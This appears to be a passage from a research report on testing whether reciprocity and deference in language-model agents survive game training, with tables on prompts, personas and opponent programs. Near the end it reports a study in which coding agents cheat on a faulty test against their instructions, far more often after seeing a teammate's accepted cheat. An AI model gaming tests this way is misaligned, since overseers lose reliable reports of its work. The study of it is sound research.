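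These models had never shown the second trait before, so its appearance wasn't the return of an old habit. Similarly, fine-tuning a greedy model on courteous customer-service chats might bring out a kindly character from its pretraining, and that character might reciprocate. Arithmetic and code are safer fine-tuning data, and the evidence is more convincing if the disposition returns after training on each of several very different datasets rather than just one.

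Further training can also change behaviour by repairing a damaged model. In He and Jiang's experiment, GRPO without a supervised warm-up left Qwen3-4B with 25% accuracy and a 75% cheating rate. The reasoning examples then raised accuracy to 51% and cut cheating to 5%. If game training leaves a model barely able to follow the rules, it may reciprocate again after unrelated training simply because it can follow them again. Testing the model's accuracy on questions about the rules and payoffs would show whether this had happened.

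Low-rank adapters can also produce a misleading return of the old disposition. If the tester keeps training the adapter that taught the model to defect, with weight decay on, the decay slowly shrinks the adapter towards zero. This brings back the original model, whether or not the old disposition survived in the model with the adapter. A penalty for moving away from the original checkpoint has a similar effect. The tester can avoid both effects by merging the game adapter into the weights, starting a new adapter, and leaving out the penalty.

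### Elasticity, or the pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to move them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a way of compressing data. A model that gives a piece of text probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so predicting text well is the same as compressing it well. If a model of limited size has to compress a huge pretraining set, a small alignment set and a little new data, the best overall compression comes from prioritizing the pretraining set. They proved that, as the amount of new data grows, compression of the alignment set worsens faster than compression of the pretraining set, by a factor proportional to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large,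 compression of the alignment set worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast.

The proof covers a model trained on all three datasets together, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new one. It also assumes that the data follow a particular long-tailed distribution. The proof gives a reason to look for elasticity, but experiments are needed to show that it occurs in real models.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples in the first round lost the behaviour they had learned faster at first, and the decline then slowed. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Because the second round taught the opposite behaviour directly, the experiment measured how easily the first round could be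 reversed, but it did not test whether the old behaviour returns without being taught.

Huang and colleagues later tested unrelated data too, and found that fine-tuning on general instructions eroded safe behaviour, fastest in models that had learned it from a narrow range of examples. Models that had learned to be broadly misaligned likewise lost most of that behaviour within a few steps of harmless training. If this also holds for training with rewards, greedy play learned in a single game should wear off fairly easily. But elasticity, the pull towards pretraining, is at best a partial explanation, because it doesn't explain why models with the same score relearned at different speeds.

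Direct evidence of movement towards the pretrained model is modest. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions, comparing examples that produced large gradients, and so pushed hardest on the weights, with examples that produced moderate ones. After training on the first kind, Llama 3.1 8B ended up closer to its pretrained version, at a KL divergence of 0.51 compared with 0.68, and further from its aligned version. The gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights, and only in the last layer. Many of the high-gradient examples called for very short answers, so the format of "unrelated" data may affect how much of the old disposition returns.

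Behaviour learned through rewards may be harder to dislodge. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Scores on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08 for a model trained to have beneficial traits and by 0.36 for a model from before any reinforcement learning. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, the resistance could come from long reward training in general rather than from the beneficial traits. If so, greedy play learned over a long run of games might also resist later training.

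Elasticity could move a model back towards its pretraining behaviour rather than its starting checkpoint's. The base models that Liu and colleagues studied tended to cooperate more than later checkpoints, and their cooperation fell less steeply as cooperating meant giving up more. A greedy model that drifted back towards pretraining might therefore end up cooperating more than its starting checkpoint did and responding less to the payoffs. Testers should compare the whole pattern of play with the starting checkpoint's, not just the cooperation rate.

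### The missing experiment

A limited search found no published experiment that trains a model out of cooperation or reciprocity in games and then fine-tunes it further to test whether the disposition survived. The search did not look specifically for work on deference. In the closest experiment, Tennant and colleagues used moral rewards to reverse a selfish strategy, but calculating savings from it would require knowing how many updates a suitable control needed.

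The missing experiment would start with a model whose reciprocity gap is known, such as the Qwen model that Piche and colleagues trained, and use naive self-play to make it greedy. Researchers would save one checkpoint soon after the gap closed and another much later. They would merge the game adapter into the weights, then train separate copies of each checkpoint on arithmetic, code and formatting. Every few hundred examples, they would measure the gap in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, with the model moving second. The model from before self-play would need the same extra training, since arithmetic might change its reciprocity too.

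Other copies would train on examples of reciprocity, the reversed rule and the unfamiliar convention. Lu and colleagues have a convenient way to produce such examples. They wrote a formula for a player's preferences, worked out the choices that best satisfied it in the sequential game, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. They made one selfish player and one moral player this way, and gave both the same beliefs about their partner. Changing the formula could produce examples for training a reciprocator and its reverse, with the same number and format for each.

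If the gap reopened after fine-tuning on arithmetic, and reopened more in the early checkpoint than in the late one, that would be strong evidence that self-play had first suppressed reciprocity and then begun to overwrite it. If it reopened only after fine-tuning on examples of reciprocity, and no faster than the model learned the unfamiliar convention, the habit would probably be gone. A much faster return after those examples would be ambiguous, since general knowledge could still explain it.

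To test deference the same way, researchers would first reward a model for keeping its answer when peers disagree without giving reasons. They would then train it on problems it solves alone and count how often it abandons correct answers when the peers return.

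## Changing the wording, the description of the game or the persona

A tester can also look for a lost disposition by changing the prompt instead of the model's weights. The tester keeps the payoffs the same but renames the actions, describes the game as a different situation or gives the model a persona. If a model that defects in its training games starts to reciprocate when the same payoffs are presented in a story about two friends, training may have changed when the model reciprocates rather than overwritten its reciprocity. The tester also has to run the same prompts on the starting checkpoint, because wording can change how a model plays even without any training on games.

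### The words "cooperate" and "defect"

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. They told each model to maximise its own total payoff and answer with one word. Their prompt named the game, called the actions Cooperate and Defect, and stated that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

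They then changed the prompt step by step. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, averaged over several games.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| A neutral "task" instead of the named game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, with every payoff doubled plus one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
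| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated at or near 100% whenever the prompt contained the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The neutral description and the new payoffs made little difference, but the models stopped cooperating so consistently when the actions were renamed. Measurements inside the 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar dependence on the two words.

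The lower rates don't mean that the larger models had become greedy, because a model that picked shapes at random would also cooperate about half the time, and the results varied a lot between games. Without the familiar words, the models had no common pattern of play. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made them always give their most probable answer, Qwen 72B chose the cooperative shape in every round, Llama 70B in 74% of rounds and Qwen 32B in 8%.

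The smallest model had the opposite problem. It nearly always defected in the named game but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs came as a neutral task, and every time once the payoffs were rescaled. Its defection seems to depend on recognising a famous game. A tester who saw it play only the named game after training could easily conclude that the training caused a pattern that was there from the start.

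Telling the larger models to think step by step in the original game also cut cooperation, from 100% to about 0% for Llama 70B, 22% for Qwen 32B and 15% for Qwen 72B. The Qwen 32B result varied widely from run to run. These rates assume that both copies cooperate equally often, in which case the distance from equilibrium that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report is twice the cooperation rate. Both checkpoints in a comparison need the same reasoning instruction, because a change in instruction could otherwise account for the whole difference between them.

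Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated six social dilemmas with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square. The three larger models cooperated in 0–39% of rounds, and Qwen 72B never exceeded 1%. But these games change more than the labels. In one of them, mutual cooperation gives the players 6 and 7 points and mutual defection gives them 5 and 6, so there is much less to gain from cooperating than in the usual prisoner's dilemma. In four of the six, the players have to choose different shapes to cooperate, which may be harder to recognise as cooperation. The test that changed only the labels is therefore better evidence that the wording matters.

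Not every model depends on those words. Pal and colleagues called the actions L and R, and Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation, as did three commercial models. Their prompt also differed in other ways, so the difference from the older Llama 70B may not be due to the model alone.

### Retesting an agent trained on neutral labels

Piche and colleagues trained models to play the prisoner's dilemma with the actions labelled A and B. If part of a model's cooperation depends on the word "cooperate", this training may not have changed that part. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, neither of which tested it directly. The models did become somewhat less cooperative under the neutral labels, but they may have had a stronger habit of cooperating under the ordinary words, and that habit may have survived the training.

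The toy model of reciprocity shows how to check. Suppose g is 2, b is −1 under neutral labels, and the word "cooperate" adds 4 to b. Training then subtracts 4 from b, either under all labels or only under neutral ones. The table shows how often the model cooperates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects.

| | Labels A and B | Labels "cooperate" and "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 73% / 27% | 99% / 95% |
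| Training pushes against cooperation everywhere | 5% / 1% | 73% / 27% |
| Training pushes only under neutral labels | 5% / 1% | 99% / 95% |

Both trained models cooperate again when the old labels are restored. In the first model, training still reduces the tendency to cooperate under those labels, and the labels only offset that effect. In the second, training never changed how the model plays under them. Comparing each model with the starting checkpoint under the same labels can distinguish the two cases. The comparison should include the reciprocity gap as well as the cooperation rate, because the starting checkpoint cooperates with nearly everyone under the old labels and its gap is only 4 points.

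A trained agent should play the game again in three versions, one with the original wording, one framed as a friend's request and one framed as a workplace task. In the second, two friends might each decide every weekend whether to help the other move furniture. In the third, two analysts might each decide every day whether to check the other's figures before finishing their own. The payoffs can stay at 5, 3, 1 and 0 points in both new versions, and the agent can move second, as in the sequential prisoner's dilemma.

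Such descriptions have had large effects on models not trained with multi-agent rewards. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) describes an experiment by Lorè and colleagues in which GPT-4 played the same prisoner's dilemma in four settings. It cooperated as much as possible when the players were friends seeking a compromise, and as little as possible when they were chief executives, industry leaders discussing environmental rules or colleagues competing for a promotion. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result shows why a baseline is needed. If an agent cooperated only with friends before training and still does so afterwards, training has not reduced its cooperation.

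Multiplying every payoff by the same number can change how often a model cooperates, even though it doesn't change which choice pays more. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged from 37% to 45%. The size of the effect also varied with the language of the prompt, but the translations weren't equivalent. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward.

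An agent trained on payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 might play differently in the same game with payoffs of 500, 300, 100 and 0. If it reciprocates only at the larger scale and the starting checkpoint reciprocated at both, that is evidence of re-scoping. If the starting checkpoint also reciprocated only at the larger scale, training had no reciprocity to remove at the smaller one.

Trying many prompts also raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose a model cooperates 10% of the time whatever its partner does, and a tester samples 50 choices after cooperation and 50 after defection for each of 40 wordings. The standard error of each reciprocity gap is 6 percentage points, so the largest of the 40 gaps will be around 13 points by chance. The tester should repeat any promising wording with fresh samples from separate games, because choices within one game influence each other.

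Training may affect behaviour unevenly across contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training meant to change a model's whole character often has such narrow effects, training on a few games could easily leave cooperation intact elsewhere. The team wasn't writing about multi-agent rewards, though, and Jiao and colleagues found that a model trained to defect also became more selfish outside its game.

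Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on documents about Claude's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the training material. Teaching a model to explain why one action was better than another was often more effective than only showing it good behaviour. The reward in a matrix game comes with no such explanation, so its effects may be narrower. But a model that reasons before it moves could still learn a general argument for defecting, so the training record should include its reasoning as well as its moves.

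### How far a persona moves play

Persona prompts can greatly change how models play, and not always in the intended direction. In the same experiments, Han and colleagues told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. A negative number means the models cooperated more when told to be selfish.

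| Model | Small payoffs (all at most 1) | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |

Qwen's reversal is too large to dismiss as noise, but Han and colleagues couldn't determine its cause. The models may have misread the payoffs. The game described a criminal interrogation in which the numbers were penalties, so lower was better. Two players who both chose option B, the cooperative choice, received 2 each, and two who both chose option A received 6 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose A received 0 and the other 10.

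A model that mistook the penalties for points would see B as the selfish option and A as the cooperative one. Against a partner choosing A, B would seem to earn 10 points and A only 6. Against a partner choosing B, B would seem to earn 2 and A nothing. The model could then follow its persona and still produce a reversed result. This wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only at small payoffs, unless they misread decimals more often. A simple check would be to ask each model which outcome is best for it and which is best for the pair.

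Personas can also be more detailed. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used Social Value Orientation, the measure of concern for others' payoffs mentioned earlier. A person makes six choices about how to divide points with someone else, and the averages give an angle:

angle = arctan((average points to other − 50) / (average points to self − 50))

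Someone who always takes the most points available, and breaks ties in the other person's favour, averages 92.5 points for themselves and 55.8 for the other person. The angle is about 8 degrees, which counts as individualistic. If both averages are 80, the angle is 45 degrees, which counts as prosocial.

Saponara and colleagues put real people's answers into the prompts of eight models, which then played the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. Passing helps a player only if the other passes too. The first player can take 30 points on its first turn, leaving 10 for the second. If it passes and the second player takes, the first gets 20, but if both pass, the first can take 90 on its next turn.

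Overall, more prosocial personas made the models less likely to take the pot. The exception was the last turn of a version in which a final pass left both players with nothing, so taking was better for both. The personas also brought the models' choices closer to those of human players, reducing the average error by 25% in that version and by 36% in a second version, where a final pass split the pot equally. The models had matched people poorly to begin with. In the first version, a player tossing a coin at every turn matched people better than all but two of the models did.

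GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the equal-split version, although it scored below 23% on a test of the game's rules. A model given a persona can therefore show believable social behavior without understanding the game well, and a trained agent could do the same.

Saponara and colleagues also measured the models' angles without a persona. When they asked GPT-5.4 to predict another participant's choices instead of making its own, its answers moved from self-interested to prosocial. Listing the options in reverse order also shifted the results of several models. On average, these angles did not predict how the models played without a persona. The researchers concluded that their method works because models can translate a described preference into matching choices, whether or not they have stable preferences.

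### Telling a role from a habit

The main weakness of persona tests is that a capable model can play a cooperative role without having any tendency to cooperate. Saponara and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the listed choices "reflect your preferences and you must act accordingly", so it was partly following instructions when it followed the persona. A trained agent that reciprocates under such a prompt may have kept its old disposition, or it may only be imitating a reciprocator.

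How strong a prompt must be to elicit the behaviour can help distinguish suppressed dispositions from overwritten ones. The prompt "repay cooperation with cooperation" supplies the whole rule, while a mild one such as "You are a patient schoolteacher" makes cooperation more likely without specifying when to cooperate. In the toy model, a mild persona increases b, the general push towards cooperating, and doesn't change g. The table shows its effect on cooperation after cooperation and after defection in the suppressed and overwritten models introduced earlier.

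| Added to b by the persona | Suppressed model | Reciprocity gap | Overwritten model | Reciprocity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% / 1% | 4 points | 2% / 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 27% / 5% | 22 points | 12% / 12% | 0 |
| 4 | 73% / 27% | 46 points | 50% / 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 95% / 73% | 22 points | 88% / 88% | 0 |

As the push gets stronger, the suppressed model's gap grows and then shrinks, because a very strong push makes it cooperate with everyone. Testing only one extreme persona could therefore miss reciprocity that survived training. The overwritten model's gap stays at zero. In a real language model, even the schoolteacher persona might imply fairness and so supply part of the rule, so a control is needed.

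The control compares how strong a prompt the model needs to reciprocate before and after training. Before training, the tester writes a fixed series of personas, from ones that barely hint at kindness to one that states the rule for reciprocity. The starting checkpoint and the trained agent then play under every persona. If the starting checkpoint reciprocates with no persona and the trained agent does so after a slight hint, the habit probably survived training and is only fairly weakly suppressed. If the trained agent reciprocates only after reading the full rule, the result shows little beyond its ability to follow instructions.

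The series should also include personas that the model never favoured, such as a player who cooperates only after the partner defects, or one who copies the partner's move from two rounds earlier. Suppose the starting checkpoint reciprocates without a prompt but needs the full rule to play the first of these personas. If the trained agent reciprocates after a mild hint but still needs the full rule for the unfavoured persona, reciprocity has kept an advantage. If it needs the full rule for both, the advantage is gone. If a mild hint is enough for both, the agent has probably become better at role-play, so its reciprocity under a persona is weak evidence about the old habit.

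As in the fine-tuning tests, an advantage for reciprocity could still come from general knowledge. Many more characters in human writing return favours than reward betrayal, so a hint of kindness may be enough to suggest a character who returns favours. Prompt strength therefore gives only an upper estimate of how much of the habit survived.

Phelps and Russell's experiment with GPT-3.5 offers a useful design for testing whether a habit returns across many versions of the same persona or only with one particular wording. They wrote three descriptions for each of four dispositions (cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish) and three controls, including "You are a helpful assistant". None of the descriptions mentioned the payoffs. For each description, they randomly varied the action labels, their order and capitalisation, and whether the model had to explain its choice. The cooperative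 characters showed some signs of reciprocity in the repeated game.

### Changing the rank or expertise of the other agent

A tester can probe deference by changing how the prompt describes the other agent. In the earlier invoice example, an agent calculates a total of 412 and another agent reports 421 without showing any working. The prompt can introduce the other agent as an intern, a colleague, a department head or an accountant. If reward training has taught the agent to ignore colleagues but it still defers to the department head, its deference may be re-scoped.

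Rank and expertise need separate treatment, because an expert's answer is better evidence than a stranger's. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, the accountant is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When their answers differ, the chance that only the accountant is right is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The chance that only the agent is right is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. To maximize accuracy, the agent should switch to the accountant's answer. If the other agent is right only 60% of the time, the figures become 12% and 32%, and the agent should keep its own answer.

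A cleaner test therefore states the other agent's past accuracy and varies only its rank. If the prompt says that both an intern and a department head have been right on 60% of similar invoices, a rational agent should keep its answer of 412 in both cases. If the tested agent instead switches 10% of the time for the intern and 45% for the department head, the 35-point difference measures its deference to rank. The starting checkpoint provides the baseline. The agent's own persona should stay the same, because describing it as a junior assistant would invite it to act submissively.

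Models already respond to such descriptions before any training on games, as the earlier results for professors and fellow AI assistants show. Most reward training pairs a model with copies of itself, all of the same rank, so it may not change deference to a supervisor. A test that uses only peers would not detect this.

Role-play is a problem here too, because an agent may yield to a department head only because the prompt reads like a scene in which subordinates obey. As a control, the tester can include titles that carry no authority over the task, such as a visiting head chef in the invoice example, and an invented title, such as "second-tier reviewer". If the trained agent yields equally to every impressive title, including those that had no effect on the starting checkpoint, it is probably role-playing. If it yields most to the titles that most influenced the starting checkpoint, and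 in the same order, the starting checkpoint's deference is a better explanation.

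## Play against opponents absent from training

Another test keeps the weights and the prompt the same and changes the partner. Self-play can hide a surviving habit of reciprocity because greedy copies give each other almost no cooperation to return. Suppose a trained agent cooperates 2% of the time whatever its partner does. In 100 ten-round games against a copy of itself, it makes 900 moves after the opening round. On average, about 18 of these follow a round in which only its partner cooperated and fewer than one follows mutual cooperation, which is too few to show how the agent treats a cooperative partner.

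Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a model's next move after each possible outcome of a round. A tester can also use the answers to calculate how the model would fare against any partner that looks back one round. But the method misses behavior that depends on a longer history. When the prompt described two past rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. Testers therefore also need to run full games with partners that the agent doesn't meet in self-play.

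### Six opponents

Five of the opponents can be simple programs. The table shows the average number of rounds, out of ten, in which each of three kinds of agent would cooperate with each program. The top row shows self-play for comparison.

| Opponent | Agent that always defects | Agent that defects first, then copies its partner | Agent that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0 | 0 | 5 |
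| Always cooperates | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Apologiser | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Random player | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |

The agent that always defects and the agent that copies look identical in self-play, but four of the five programs separate them.

A constant cooperator shows whether an agent cooperates in return or exploits its opponent. The tester also needs a constant defector, because an agent that cooperates with everyone would cooperate with the constant cooperator too. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, so an agent that exploits it loses reward in later rounds. An agent that exploits the constant cooperator but comes to cooperate with tit-for-tat is probably responding to retaliation.

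The apologiser defects three times and then cooperates for the rest of the game, so it tests forgiveness. In games with messages, it can also apologise and keep defecting, which shows whether words alone are enough to earn forgiveness. The random player can't reward or punish, so an agent gains nothing by being kind to it. Playing against it also makes it more likely that every combination of last moves will occur.

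The sixth opponent is a language model with different training. It makes mistakes, sends messages and has habits that no simple program has. This makes the test more realistic but gives the tester less control over what the agent sees.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) used thirteen programs of this kind for the prisoner's dilemma. Across ten cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2.1% and 1.0%, so that model would have almost no reciprocity to lose in further training.

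But published figures can't replace a test of the starting checkpoint. In Affonso's study, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), while Pal and colleagues found that the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The two studies used different prompts, and Affonso pooled several games, including one about avoiding a crowded bar, where doing the opposite of others can be the better strategy.

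An opponent absent from training may also resemble one the agent has already played. At the start of self-play, the agent's partner is the starting checkpoint, which may cooperate often. If training rewards the agent for exploiting that partner, the agent may later exploit a constant cooperator because of what it learned in those early games. The training logs show which histories the agent met and how often.

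### Separating the partner's move from one's own

An agent's next move can depend on its partner's last move, its own, or both. Han and colleagues separate these effects using the agent's probability of cooperating after each pair of last moves. In the labels below, the first letter is the agent's own move, so CD means the agent cooperated and its partner defected.

reciprocity = [(CC − CD) + (DC − DD)] / 2

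persistence = [(CC − DC) + (CD − DD)] / 2

Reciprocity here is the reciprocity gap from earlier, averaged over the agent's own last move. Persistence is the agent's tendency to repeat its own last move, averaged over its partner's last move. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.6 after DC and 0.1 after DD, where the first letter is its own move. Its reciprocity is (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55, and its persistence is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25, so its partner's last move affects its probability of cooperating about twice as much as its own does.

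Some researchers use CD − DC as a measure of reciprocity, which is a mistake. Subtracting the first formula from the second cancels CC and DD and leaves:

CD − DC = persistence − reciprocity

In the example, CD − DC is −0.3, so an agent that rewards cooperation seems to punish it. Reversing the sign doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with 0.4 of each would score zero. The table shows how misleading CD − DC can be for the five models that Han and colleagues tested in self-play.

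| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | CD − DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Qwen has the highest CD − DC, although it is the only model with negative reciprocity.

High persistence in these figures could come from pooling games played under cooperative and selfish personas, so it doesn't prove that the models respond to their own last move. If agents with one persona always cooperated and agents with the other always defected, each agent's last move would predict its next one perfectly, even if no agent's choice depended on its last move.

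Pooling separate training runs has the same effect, and in self-play it can also create false reciprocity. If some runs always cooperate and others always defect, partners' moves always match, so players seem to cooperate in response to cooperation. Testers should calculate both measures separately for each run and persona, using fixed opponents.

The baseline should include both reciprocity and persistence. In data from Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each have a reciprocity of 0.5, but Claude's persistence is −0.5 and GPT-4o's is +0.5. Claude always went back to cooperating after a round in which it had defected, and GPT-4o never did. If a game-trained GPT-4o met a new partner and then resumed cooperating after its own defections, that would not look like a return to its old behavior.

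### Matches between agents with different training

Piche and colleagues trained reciprocal agents with Advantage Alignment, then matched them against greedy and cooperative agents. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative agents were simple programs. In Trust-and-Split, they were Qwen models, the greedy ones trained on their own points and the cooperative ones on both agents' points. The table gives average points per round, with the first-named agent's score first.

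| Match | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and cooperative | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents had trained only with copies of themselves, so they had never played with a committed cooperator before. Their own score of 50.6 is weak evidence of how they treated one, because an agent that always requested all ten coins from an honest cooperator would average 52.5 points, and one that returned the cooperation would average 50. The cooperator's score is much more informative, because it would be 25 in the first case and 50 in the second. The cooperators earned 17.5, so the greedy agents weren't reciprocating.

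This doesn't show how much reciprocity training removed, because the only untrained model in the matches had instructions to play tit-for-tat.

The reciprocal agents appear to exploit cooperators in both games, but two of the eight training runs in each game ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored like the greedy agents in the table, the other six averaged about 43 points against cooperators in Trust-and-Split, who averaged about 44. The apparent exploitation in that game could therefore come entirely from the two greedy runs. In Split No-Comm, the reciprocal agents still have a modest advantage after the same correction, with about 131 points to their partners' 114.

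A partner can also teach an agent to cooperate. When Piche and colleagues used naive training on a new agent against a frozen reciprocal agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer earned more reward. It might then cooperate with an unfamiliar cooperator without having kept any habit from before that training.

### When defection is a response

An agent that defects against a defector may still have a disposition to cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired four models, none specially trained on games, in every combination for 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models cooperated in every round when they played each other. When one of them played Llama 3 8B, which nearly always defects in this game, both settled into defecting, and the larger model cooperated in at most about three rounds on average.

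The larger models had the same weights and instructions in both situations, so they defected in response to their partner. A tester who saw only the games with Llama 3 8B could easily have concluded that the larger models had no disposition to cooperate.

These matches are less informative about how the larger models would treat a partner that changed its behaviour. Nearly every round ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so the agent's own last move almost always matched its partner's. The larger models must have responded to defection at first, since they stopped cooperating, but after that they may have just been repeating their own last move. Replacing Llama 3 8B with the apologiser would show whether they start cooperating again.

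A goal in the prompt can also make a model defect against everyone. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five of their models switched to constant or nearly constant defection. "Maximize your own number of points" had almost the same effect on three of them. The trained agent and the starting checkpoint therefore need the same goal in their prompts.

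### Partners who change every round

Reciprocity is easier when players keep the same partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, with each model told to maximise its own points. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The table shows average scores, scaled so that 0 is what each player earns if all defect and 1 is what each earns if all cooperate.

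| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 |
| Same partner throughout | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with a record of its recent moves | 0.32 |
| New partner each round, with a record that also covers its past partners | 0.23 |

With changing partners, the models defected 80–100% of the time against agents that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record. Agents lacked a record only in the opening round, so this surprising difference may have arisen simply because the models became less cooperative as the game went on.

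Returning a favour is different from rewarding a stranger for being kind to someone else. Training could remove one habit and leave the other, so both checkpoints should play with fixed and changing partners. They also need records of the same length, because Tewolde and colleagues found that longer records were associated with less cooperation when partners changed.

### Habits that appear after a teammate acts

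Some behaviour rarely appears until an agent sees another agent do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. These results come from one OpenAI model whose weights never changed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

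Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission, or because it gives them a method that works. There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But 68% is still high, and 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, even though the reviewer rejected nearly all of those cheats.

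Tests of reciprocity have a similar problem, because an agent that cooperates with a cooperative partner may be showing an old habit of returning cooperation or just copying the partner's move. As a control, the tester can show the agent a record of two strangers cooperating and then pair it with a constant defector. If the record makes the agent cooperate with the defector too, imitation is the better explanation.

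The effect can also carry over from one task to the next. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Each test opponent therefore needs a new conversation, because otherwise an agent might cooperate with the random player only because it has just finished a friendly game with someone else.

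Agents that can see each other's work aren't independent samples. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testers should therefore treat each large group as one observation and repeat the test with new groups.

### What kindness to a new cooperator means

Suppose a trained agent defects in self-play but sometimes cooperates with a constant cooperator. This cooperation may be an old habit that survived training, a new strategy learned during training, or an error caused by an unfamiliar history. The table gives one possible example of each, with the agent from the worked example as the starting checkpoint. In the old-habit example, training has lowered the toy model's score by 2.5 after every outcome, which makes the agent more likely to defect.

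| Agent | CC | CD | DC | DD | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Old habit under a push | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Learned strategy of copying | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Confusion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

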